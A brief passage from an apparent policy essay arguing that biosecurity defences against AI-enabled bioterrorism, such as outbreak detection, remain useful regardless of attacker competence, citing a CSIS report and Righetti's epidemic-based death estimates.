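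These defences would be useful even if the incompetence argument were right. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* notes that the cost and expertise needed for biological weapons had been falling for nearly a century before today's chatbots. Outbreak detection also works against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents. Righetti based his estimate of deaths on natural epidemics, which will continue even if no attacker ever succeeds.
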